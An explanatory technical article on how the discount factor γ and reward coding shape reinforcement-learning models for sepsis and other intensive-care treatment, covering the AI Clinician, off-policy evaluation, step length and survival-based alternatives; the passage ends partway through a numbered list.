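# Discount factors in medical reinforcement learning: weighing survival against short-term physiological improvement

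## What is a discount factor in a model that recommends treatment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. When the decisions are medical treatments, the rewards represent the goals of treatment, such as survival or better blood pressure. Some of these results appear within an hour and others only after weeks, so the model's designer must decide how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The discount factor, written γ (the Greek letter gamma), sets this weighting. It is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each time step before the reward arrives. A low γ makes the next few hours count most, while a γ near 1 counts distant outcomes almost in full.

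Much of the medical work comes from intensive care, where monitors and laboratory tests produce detailed records of every patient. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them about drug dosing. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has become the standard test case.

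### One patient, one decision every four hours

A hypothetical 64-year-old woman has pneumonia, and her blood pressure is falling. Her doctors can give her intravenous fluids, which increase the volume of her blood, or vasopressors such as norepinephrine, which narrow her blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional order as fluids first, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, then vasopressors if the shock persists. The right balance between the two is still disputed. Fluid that restores her blood pressure this afternoon may harm her later in the week by overloading her organs, and *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* notes that doctors may then have to remove it with diuretics.

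A reinforcement learning model divides this patient's stay into time steps, here four hours long. Her state at each step summarizes her age, illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. The action is the treatment for the next four hours, such as a moderate volume of fluid and no vasopressor. She then moves to a new state, with some probability for each possible state, and a reward may follow. A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol, but one that can use far more detail about the individual.

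### Return, value and the choice of γ

Number the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the last one, $T$, and write $r_t$ for the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The return from step $t$ onwards is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $k$ counts how many steps ahead a reward lies. Nobody knows the return in advance, because the same dose helps one patient and fails another. Designers therefore work with the value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$: the return to expect on average from state $s$ if policy $\pi$ chooses every treatment from there on. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of one state to the values of the states that may come next:

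$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

In this equation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the patient then moves to state $s'$, and $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving there.

As an invented example, suppose the next step brings no reward, γ is 0.99, and the patient can move to a state worth 60 or a state worth 20. More fluid leads to the better state with probability 0.7, and a vasopressor does so with probability 0.5. Fluid is then worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20) = 47.5, and the vasopressor 0.99 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20) = 39.6, so the best policy gives fluid. Policy iteration, a common algorithm, repeats such comparisons across all states until no choice changes.

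Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward fourteen steps away has a weight of γ¹⁴. With four-hour steps, the weights are as follows.

| γ | Weight of a reward one day (6 steps) ahead | Weight of a reward 14 steps ahead | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 step (4 hours) |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 10 steps (40 hours) |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 100 steps (about 17 days) |
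| 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |

The effective horizon is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + ..., and it shows roughly how far ahead rewards still matter. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is ten steps, but rewards do not stop counting there, and one ten steps ahead keeps 35% of its weight. At γ = 0 only the reward for the present step counts. At γ = 1 the infinite sum has no finite value, but this is not a problem for hospital data because every patient's record ends.

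The horizon in hours also depends on the length of the step. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 17 days with four-hour steps but only about 17 hours with ten-minute steps, so γ means little without the step length.

### Rewards at the end and rewards along the way

A terminal reward comes once, at the end of the record, usually for survival or death. Liu and colleagues review a model for choosing medications in which the reward was +15 if the patient survived to leave hospital, −15 if the patient died, and 0 at every other step. An intermediate reward comes at each step and depends on the patient's physiology or course of treatment. Liu and colleagues also describe a model for taking patients off mechanical ventilators, with a decision every ten minutes. It penalized each additional hour on the ventilator and rewarded stable vital signs and laboratory results after the breathing tube was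 removed.

A terminal reward for survival measures what patients care about, but it arrives late and only once, so a single number has to settle the merit of a dozen or more doses. Intermediate rewards give feedback after every dose. Their weakness is that somebody has to trust the measurement behind them, and in sepsis that measurement is usually one of the following:

- Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Doctors have traditionally aimed to keep it above 65.
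- Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen or when the liver clears it slowly. A level above about 2 millimoles per litre is a warning sign, and a falling level usually counts as improvement.
- The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. The total runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. The points for the circulation depend on the vasopressor dose as well as on the pressure, so a drug that restores the pressure can leave the score no better.

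### The AI Clinician

The best-known model of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. They excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. For each remaining patient, they extracted 48 variables in four-hour steps over at most 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.

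A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 patient states, so that patients in the same state resembled one another. The team divided the doses of fluid into five levels, no fluid and four ranges of increasing volume, and did the same for vasopressors, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often patients in the Boston records moved from one state to another after each treatment. The only reward was terminal: +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. (The test hospitals had no 90-day data, so survival to discharge took its place there.)

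Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), explaining why they had not based the reward on blood pressure. They wrote that 90-day survival "is what matters to patients" and that treatment that improves short-term numbers can lead to worse survival. They conceded that a four-hour time step is coarse, but defended it as a first compromise between the available data and how quickly patients' conditions change.

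The team set γ at 0.99 because, according to the 2018 article, this puts nearly as much importance on late deaths as on early ones. The longest records have 18 steps, and at the first decision a death at the end of such a record still carries 84% of its full penalty. At γ = 0.9 it would carry 17%. However, "late" refers only to time within the 72-hour record. The team attached the 90-day outcome to the end of that record, so a death on day 60 incurred the −100 penalty at the last recorded step, and the weeks in between were not discounted. In this design, γ gives outcomes less weight in long records than in short ones, which can affect the choice of treatment even in a model rewarded only for survival.

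On a scale from −100 to +100, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the doctors' actual treatment in the test hospitals at 56.9 and that of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations.

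### Estimating a policy's value from old records

No patient in the study had received treatment on the AI Clinician's advice. The model came from offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from past records without trying any treatment. A characteristic failure of this method is to favor treatments that rarely appear in the records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applied a standard algorithm to the same sepsis problem and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm ranked minimal treatment, which had almost no record, above treatments with bad recorded outcomes. Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by discarding any transition that occurred fewer than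 five times in their data.

The value of 84.5 is likewise an estimate from records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Off-policy evaluation is the name for such estimates, and the AI Clinician's team used a form of it called weighted importance sampling. Each record $n$ receives a weight that compares two probabilities at every step, that of the actual treatment under the new policy $\pi_e$ and that of the same treatment under the doctors' policy $\pi_b$:

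$$w_n = \prod_{t=0}^{T_n} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} \qquad\qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_n w_n G_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

$T_n$ is the last step of record $n$, and $G_n$ is that record's return. The estimate $\hat V$ is a weighted average of the returns that gives more weight to records in which the doctors' choices agree more closely with the new policy.

A record's weight is a product with one factor per step, so if the new policy allows only one treatment per state, a single disagreement between doctor and policy makes the weight zero and the record drops out. If doctors choose the recommended treatment three times in ten, they agree with the policy throughout a four-step record about once in 120 cases, and throughout a fourteen-step record about once in 20 million. In theory the rare long match receives an enormous weight to make up for its rarity, but a few thousand records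 will hardly ever contain one. Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it followed the recommendation 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other treatments, which keeps every record in the sum. However, if the 1% falls evenly on the other 24 treatments, each disagreement still makes a record's weight some 2,400 times smaller than agreement at that step would have done.

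Gottesman and colleagues measured the effect on a sepsis cohort from the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy, and their records lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even under a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had a weight above zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as the formula above does, makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias, a tradeoff that *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes. It does not recover information from the patients whose weight is zero. The problem persists in larger databases. For a stroke registry with 44,894 patients in the evaluation, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 93.6, calculated as $(\sum w_n)^2 / \sum w_n^2$. This is the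 number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information.

The few records that remain are also unusual. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, one weighted estimator ranked it above every alternative, because the only matching records came from patients well enough to need neither. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues accepted this explanation for the no-treatment policy but denied that it applied to their own policy, the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That shows the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold treatment, but not that enough matching records supported the estimate. By the reply's figures, in about a third of the 750 states, no more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

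A rule of thumb from Gottesman and colleagues relates such values to mortality. With a mortality of $m$ and an average record of $\bar T$ steps, the value is roughly $\gamma^{\bar T} \times 100 \times (1 - 2m)$. The Boston records averaged 14.4 steps. If those in the test hospitals were about as long, their actual mortality of 16.4% gives a value of 58, close to the 56.9 reported for the doctors. A value of 84.5 would require a mortality of about 1%, or below 8% even without discounting. In the same article, Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had uniformly failed, so an estimate this good reflects the evaluation method more than the policy.

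The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommended ones is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a learned policy, a random-dose policy and a no-treatment policy, and in all three, patients appeared to do best when their doctors agreed with the policy. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, which is enough to produce this pattern. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both this critique and the AI Clinician paper.

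### Since 2018

The team never presented the AI Clinician as a finished product, and in 2019 called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. It was next studied in what the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* calls shadow mode, in which the doctors on duty do not see the recommendations. According to a trial registry entry, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, off-duty clinicians reviewed them instead, and the second study was meant to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units of two NHS trusts.

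Newer systems still rely on the same kind of evidence. VentPilot, a model for ventilator settings published in October 2026, learned offline from patient records and the preferences of intensive care doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that, among patients treated without VentPilot's guidance, those whose care came closer to its recommendations spent 5.0 more days off the ventilator in one hospital's records and 3.1 more in another's.

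A randomised trial in sepsis has now tested the AI Clinician's general direction, less fluid and earlier vasopressors, though not the model itself. *ARISE FLUIDS* (Morgenstern, 2026) reviews this trial of 1,000 adults whose blood pressure stayed low after a first litre of fluid. In the first 24 hours, the group on early vasopressors received about half as much fluid as the other group (1,140 mL against 2,248 mL), and 87% of them received a vasopressor against 68%. By day 90, the median patient in each group had spent 76 days alive and out of hospital. The trial compared two general strategies, so doses fitted to the individual patient might still do better. But if less fluid and more vasopressor were by themselves worth anything close to the gap between 56.9 and 84.5, some benefit should have appeared in a trial of this size.

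## How does discounting change a model rewarded only for survival?

A model like the AI Clinician receives a single reward, at the end of a patient's record, so γ only shrinks that reward according to the number of steps before it arrives. If every record had the same number of steps, all returns would shrink by the same factor and the ranking of treatments would not change. But records differ in length, partly because of the treatment. One patient leaves intensive care within a day, while another needs a week. With γ below 1, a model meant to be rewarded for survival alone is therefore also rewarded or penalized for speed.

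### Weight per step and weight per hour

With four-hour steps, an outcome 72 hours away is 18 steps away, so its weight is γ¹⁸. The last column of the table shows how long the weight takes to halve, which is ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps.

| γ | Weight of an outcome 18 steps (72 hours) ahead | Time in which the weight halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 26 hours |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 54 hours |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 11.5 days |
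| 1 | 1 | never |

At the first decision of an 18-step record, the usual formula for the return gives the final reward a weight of γ¹⁷ (0.84 at γ = 0.99) instead of γ¹⁸. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the formula doesn't discount the first reward, even though that reward arrives at the end of the first step. If the step length is fixed, this is harmless because it multiplies every return by the same factor.

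Changing the step length without changing γ does more damage, because one-hour steps discount a day's delay four times as often as four-hour steps. To keep the discounting per hour constant when the step changes from Δ to Δ′ hours, the designer has to convert γ:

$$\gamma' = \gamma^{\Delta'/\Delta}$$

A γ of 0.99 at four-hour steps is equivalent to 0.99^(1/4) = 0.9975 at one-hour steps, and a γ of 0.99 at one-hour steps is equivalent to 0.99⁴ = 0.96 at four-hour steps. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) uses the same rule and also multiplies each step's reward by the length of the step. Without this scaling, a model with hourly rewards would collect four times as much as a model with a reward every four hours. A terminal reward doesn't need scaling because it comes only once.

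Designers do not always adjust γ for the length of their time steps. In *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model, rewarded mainly for survival at 28 days, to recommend temperature and blood pressure targets. They set γ at 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones, which is almost the same reason the AI Clinician's team gave. But their steps last two hours, so 72 hours make 36 steps and the outcome's weight falls to 0.70. A γ of 0.995 would have kept it at 0.83.

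### Sun and Tang's comparison of step lengths

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested how much the step length matters. Ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies they list used only four-hour steps. They divided the records of 18,377 intensive care stays from the Boston database four times, into steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Each record covered at most 80 hours around the onset of sepsis, and 5.9% of the stays ended in death. The reward was +100 for survival and 0 otherwise.

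Sun and Tang trained separate policies for each step length with an algorithm that considers only treatments that doctors gave reasonably often in similar states. For one version of the algorithm, they estimated these frequencies before training from the most similar states in the records and kept them fixed. In the other version, a neural network learned to estimate them during training. They then tested every policy on the data at all four step lengths. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, for example, they repeated each recommendation for four hours.

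For learning, they kept γ at 0.99 throughout.

| Step length | Steps in 80 hours | Weight of an outcome 80 hours ahead at γ = 0.99 | γ equivalent to 0.99 at four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 0.45 | 0.9975 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The evaluation used a γ of 1, so each policy's value is an estimated survival percentage. The doctors' own treatment scored 94.1%. With the fixed estimate of doctors' choices, the policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall. On one-hour data, they scored 95.8% and 96.3%, while the eight-hour policy scored 93.3%. The four-hour policy scored 97.6% on the same data, but with an effective sample size of only 26. On four-hour data, all four policies scored between 94.4% and 94.9%. The neural network version gave less consistent results.

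These differences are small, and the confidence intervals overlap. On one-hour data, the interval is 94.1 to 98.0 for the two-hour policy and 91.6 to 96.4 for the eight-hour policy. Because γ was constant, changing the step length also changed the discount over time. An outcome loses 21% of its weight per day of delay at one-hour steps, but only 3% at eight-hour steps. If steep discounting lowers survival, the one-hour policy did well despite its steeper discount, and converting γ might have improved it further. Repeating the comparison with the values in the last column would separate the effect of the step from that of the discount.

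Outside intensive care, the time between decisions may vary. Patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, have blood tests at irregular intervals, and the doctor may adjust the dose at each visit. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, therefore multiply the value of the next visit by $\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the actual time until that visit. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per day, a visit after one week has a weight of 0.93 and a visit after four weeks 0.75, whereas discounting once per visit would give both a weight of 0.99. In a simulated problem with varying intervals, only the algorithms with this correction learned the best policy, and Fatemi and colleagues report similar results on data from warfarin trials.

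### A death on day 60

Even a correctly converted γ discounts the outcome by the wrong amount if the model receives that outcome at the wrong time. The AI Clinician receives its 90-day outcome when the patient's record ends, so discounting can treat the later of two deaths as the earlier one if that patient's record ends first.

Suppose one patient dies at hour 72, the end of an 18-step record. Another patient's record ends at hour 24, after six steps, and that patient dies on day 60. The penalty for each death arrives at the end of the record. Discounted from the start of each record, the first death has a weight of 0.83 and the second has a weight of 0.94, so the second counts for more even though it came eight weeks later.

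If each penalty were instead applied on the day of death, a death on day 60 would hardly count at the same γ, because it is 360 four-hour steps away and 0.99³⁶⁰ is 0.027. γ would have to be about 0.9995 to give that death the weight of 0.83 that the AI Clinician gives to an outcome at hour 72. Applying the penalty early avoids most of this discounting.

*medR* (2026), a method for designing rewards for treatment models, keeps the values of +100 and −100 but bases them on survival to discharge from intensive care instead of survival at 90 days, because a penalty for a death 60 days after discharge may give the model a misleading signal about the earlier treatment. This change brings the outcome closer in time to the treatment but ignores deaths soon after discharge.

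### A slower treatment that saves more lives

A hypothetical patient has two possible treatments. Treatment A has an 80% survival rate, and the outcome is known after 18 four-hour steps. Treatment B has a 75% survival rate, and the outcome is known after 3 steps. A model meant only to maximize survival should choose A.

With rewards of +100 and −100, the average final reward is 100 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 60 for A and 100 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 50 for B. Discounting multiplies these by γ¹⁸ and γ³. With rewards of 1 and 0, the averages before discounting are the survival probabilities, 0.80 and 0.75.

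| Rewards for survival and death | γ | Value of A | Value of B | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 and −100 | 1 | 60 | 50 | A |
| +100 and −100 | 0.99 | 50.1 | 48.5 | A |
| +100 and −100 | 0.95 | 23.8 | 42.9 | B |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| 1 and 0 | 0.99 | 0.668 | 0.728 | B |

Whenever B has the higher value, the best policy gives up five lives in every hundred patients to learn the outcome 60 hours sooner.

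The break-even γ is the one at which both treatments have the same value. For rewards of +100 and −100:

$$60\,\gamma^{18} = 50\,\gamma^{3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma^{15} = \tfrac{50}{60} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma = \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{1/15} \approx 0.988$$

For rewards of 1 and 0:

$$0.80\,\gamma^{18} = 0.75\,\gamma^{3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma^{15} = 0.9375 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma \approx 0.996$$

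The common choice of 0.99 lies between the two, so the recommendation depends on which pair of rewards the designer happened to pick.

The result also depends on the step length. If the designer switches to one-hour steps and leaves γ at 0.99, A's outcome is 72 steps away and B's is 12. Even with rewards of +100 and −100, A is worth 60 × 0.99⁷² = 29.1 and B is worth 50 × 0.99¹² = 44.3, although the patient and treatments are the same. At one-hour steps, the break-even values of γ rise to 0.997 and 0.999.

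In real records the outcome does not arrive after a fixed number of steps. If $N$ is the number of steps until the outcome, $p$ the probability of survival, and $R_+$ and $R_-$ the rewards for survival and death, the value of a treatment is

$$V = p\,R_+\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N \mid \text{survival}] + (1-p)\,R_-\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N \mid \text{death}]$$

Survival and death can thus have different average weights. In Sun and Tang's data, a typical death would be discounted somewhat more than a typical survival, because patients who died spent an average of 61.4 hours in intensive care and survivors 45.7 hours. At γ = 0.99, a survival at 45.7 hours would have a weight of 0.89 and a death at 61.4 hours a weight of 0.86 with four-hour steps. With one-hour steps, the weights would be 0.63 and 0.54.

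### Why the coding of the reward matters

Changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to +100 and −100 can change which treatment ranks first when γ is below 1. The change multiplies each reward by 200 and then subtracts 100. The multiplication scales all values by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The subtraction lowers the value of a treatment whose outcome arrives after $n$ steps by $100\gamma^n$ points. At γ = 1, every treatment loses the same 100 points, so the ranking stays the same. At γ = 0.99, A loses 83.5 points and B loses 97.0, which is enough to move A from second place to first.

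Studies code survival and death in several ways. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, describe equal and opposite rewards for survival and death as a widely used baseline, and Sun and Tang used +100 and 0. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, also mentions models with a penalty for death and no reward for survival. With only a penalty for death, A has the higher value at every γ above 0, because it causes fewer deaths and the deaths come later. But this coding can also favor a treatment with lower survival. If the slower treatment had 75% survival and the faster one had 80%, the slower treatment would have the higher value at any γ below 0.985.

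B has 75% survival after 3 steps. The next table gives the survival rate at which a treatment with an outcome after 18 steps would match it.

| γ | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards +100 and −100 | Rewards 0 and −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.995 | 80.9% | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| 0.99 | 87.2% | 79.1% | 70.9% |
| 0.95 | impossible | impossible | 46.0% |

At γ = 0.95, a treatment whose outcome takes 18 steps cannot match B under the first two codings, even if it saves everyone. If the only reward is a penalty for death, a slow enough treatment can match B while saving fewer than half of the patients.

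Discounting shrinks a final reward towards zero the later it arrives, so delay lowers the value when the average final reward is positive and raises it when the average is negative. Rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death therefore always favor reaching the outcome sooner, while rewards of 0 for survival and −100 for death always favor delay. Rewards of +100 and −100 favor a sooner outcome when the chance of survival is above 50%, as it is for most patients with sepsis, and delay when it is below 50%, as it is for the sickest.

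Suppose such a patient has a 30% chance of survival with a treatment that takes 3 steps and a 25% chance with one that takes 18. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the 3-step treatment has the higher value at γ = 0.99 (−38.8 against −41.7). At γ = 0.95, the 18-step treatment has the higher value (−19.9 against −34.3), even though it gives the patient a lower chance of survival.

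### Postponed deaths and early discharges

The incentive to delay death is clearest for a patient who will die whatever the doctors do. With a penalty of −100 and γ = 0.99, a death after 3 four-hour steps has a value of −97.0, and a death after 18 steps has a value of −83.5. The best policy therefore postpones the death, although the patient dies in both cases. Whether the extra 60 hours of life have value in themselves is an ethical question, but designers who say they reward only survival have not decided to reward those hours.

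The larger danger is that delay competes with a real chance of survival. Suppose one treatment offers a survival probability of $p$, with the outcome after 3 steps, and another leads to certain death after 18 steps. With rewards of +100 and −100, the first treatment has the higher value only if

$$\gamma^{3}(200p - 100) > -100\,\gamma^{18} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{1-\gamma^{15}}{2}$$

At γ = 0.99 this threshold is 7.0%, so a treatment that saves 6 patients in 100 ranks below one that saves nobody but delays death by two and a half days. At γ = 0.95 the threshold is 27%. If the model is penalized for death but not rewarded for survival, the thresholds double to 14% and 54%. Rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death avoid the problem, because certain death is worth 0 whenever it occurs and any chance of survival is worth more.

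In the model estimated from the AI Clinician's records, a policy can gain more by delaying the penalty than the records suggest. Every recorded outcome arrives by hour 72, but the model's transition probabilities depend on the patient's current state and not on the time already spent in intensive care. A policy can therefore continue for more than 18 steps and postpone the penalty beyond the latest outcome in the records.

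For patients who survive, discounting creates the opposite incentive, to end the record early. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general case, in which a program receives +1 for reaching a goal. If γ is 1, the time taken doesn't affect the value of that reward, but a lower γ reduces it with every step. In intensive care the goal is often discharge. With four-hour steps, γ = 0.99 and rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death, a patient with a 90% chance of survival who stays for 72 hours has a value of 0.9 × 0.99¹⁸ = 0.75. Discharge after 24 hours has the same value if the chance of survival is 79.8%. Leaving intensive care two days earlier therefore offsets a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of survival.

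With Sun and Tang's constant γ, the drop in survival that can be traded for an earlier outcome depends on the length of the time step. Survival could fall from 90% to 84.7% with eight-hour steps and to 55.6% with one-hour steps. Rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death allow a smaller drop at the same step length, to 85.5% with four-hour steps.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* lists the inability to express secondary aims, such as a shorter stay, as a drawback of binary survival rewards. This is true at γ = 1. A lower γ favors shorter stays because a survival reward is worth more the sooner it arrives. It also sets how much chance of survival the model will trade for a shorter stay, although nobody chose γ for that purpose. The incentive to discharge early is stronger if the reward depends on survival to discharge, because a patient who dies at home the next day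 then counts as a survivor. A reward based on 90-day survival at least penalizes that death.

An experiment with software agents shows the effect this incentive can have. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to carry out long tasks across several applications, rewarding partial progress as well as success. A γ of 0.95 reduces the weight of a success by 5% for every additional turn. With discounted returns, the models made shorter attempts and failed more of the hard tasks. They did better without discounting at all three model sizes.

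The comparison with medicine is loose because such an agent decides when its task is finished, whereas a model that recommends fluids and vasopressors cannot discharge patients. It can only favor doses that tended to precede early discharge in the records, and milder illness may explain both the dose and the discharge. Ji, Oberst and colleagues found a bias towards discharge in a sepsis model, but the bias may not have come from discounting alone.

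### Values that are no longer survival probabilities

If a model receives a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting, the value of a state is the probability of survival. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark for sepsis treatment, uses these settings. If the rewards are instead +100 and −100 and γ = 0.99, a value of about 50 can mean an 80% chance of survival with the outcome 18 steps away or a 76% chance with it 3 steps away, so a doctor cannot tell the probability of survival from the value alone.

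Nanayakkara objects that discount factors make values opaque in this way, and proposes to maximize the probability of surviving the stay in intensive care directly. Let $h(s,a)$ be the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives treatment $a$ dies within the next step. The probability of surviving the stay, if the best treatments follow, is then

$$Q_S(s,a) = \big(1 - h(s,a)\big)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_S(s',a')\Big]$$

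with a value of 1 once the patient leaves intensive care alive. The factor $1 - h$ takes the place of γ. A uniform γ of 0.99 removes 1% of the value at every step for every patient, whereas here a stable patient with a 0.01% risk of dying in the next hour loses only 0.01%. For the result to be a probability, the average over next states must include only patients who are still alive, since the factor $1 - h$ has already accounted for the deaths.

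Nanayakkara tested the method on 18,472 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,828 died, using one-hour steps and a neural network to estimate $h$. The comparison model received +1 for release and −1 for death. Nanayakkara rescaled both sets of values to run from 0 to 1 and examined them over the last 24 hours before each death. The comparison model's median value was still above 0.75, as if most of these patients were doing well, while the survival method clearly separated them from the survivors. This is evidence that the survival method's values are easier to interpret, but not that it leads to better treatment, and Nanayakkara does not claim that the policies are superior. The test also does not isolate the effect of γ, because the survival method used a network trained specifically to predict death.

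The method also keeps an incentive for early discharge, because each additional hour in intensive care multiplies the value by another factor below 1 until discharge. The study excluded patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care, so its data contain no deaths that would count against releasing a patient too soon.

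## Why discount at all if the aim is survival?

At γ = 1, a survival reward has the same value whenever it arrives, so shortening a stay or postponing a death does not increase the return. Most designers still choose a lower γ. This convention comes from problems that never end, where undiscounted rewards have no finite sum. A lower γ can also produce a better policy when data are scarce. Some researchers instead interpret γ as the probability that the process continues for another step.

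### Problems that never end

If a program receives a reward at every step forever, every undiscounted return is infinite, so comparing returns cannot separate a good policy from a mediocre one. With γ below 1, the return cannot exceed $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{max}$ is the largest reward for one step. Discounting also guarantees that the usual algorithms converge. On each pass, they replace a state's value with the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows, so errors in the old values shrink by at least the factor γ. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, note that the discount factor came from economics and often has no meaning of its own in reinforcement learning.

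A hospital stay ends, so its return is finite at any γ. The algorithms also converge at γ = 1 if every policy eventually leads to death or discharge. In a model estimated from records, however, a policy might cycle among the same few states forever. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, such a cycle has a return of 0, the same as death. If the only reward is a penalty for death, the cycle's return is still 0, but that is now the same as survival.

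γ doesn't have to be exactly 1 to produce the same treatments. In a model with finitely many states and treatments, there is a threshold below 1 above which every γ gives the same best policy as γ = 1. Petrik and Scherrer rely on this result, known as Blackwell optimality. For the slower treatment with 80% survival and the faster one with 75%, the threshold was 0.988 or 0.996, depending on the coding of the reward. Designers rarely know the threshold for a model with hundreds of states, and convergence gives them no reason to avoid γ = 1.

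### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

The statistical argument for discounting is harder to dismiss. Petrik and Scherrer trained programs to play Tetris, where a cleared line counts the same whenever it comes, so the natural γ is 1. They scored the programs by the undiscounted number of lines cleared. Programs trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88 averaged just over 20,000 lines per game, compared with about 4,000 for γ = 1.

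One argument for a lower discount factor γ is that the loss has two parts. Lowering γ makes the goal slightly wrong, but it also reduces the errors from approximating the values. In Tetris, clearing a line takes about 2.5 moves, whereas approximation errors arise at every move, so a lower γ can remove more error than reward. A patient's survival reward, however, comes only once, and at γ = 0.88 it has only 10% of its full weight when it is 18 steps away.

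*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) analyses the case closest to the AI Clinician, in which the designer estimates the transition probabilities from data.

1. There are two discount factors. The evaluation γ is part of the goal and determines how to score a finished policy. The guidance γ is a setting of the planning algorithm, and the designer may choose any value up to the evaluation γ.
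2. From $n$ recorded transitions for each combination of state and treatment, the designer estimates the transition probabilities and computes the policy that is best in this estimated model at the guidance γ.
3. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all starting states, between the value of this policy and that of the truly best one. Both values use the true probabilities and the evaluation γ.
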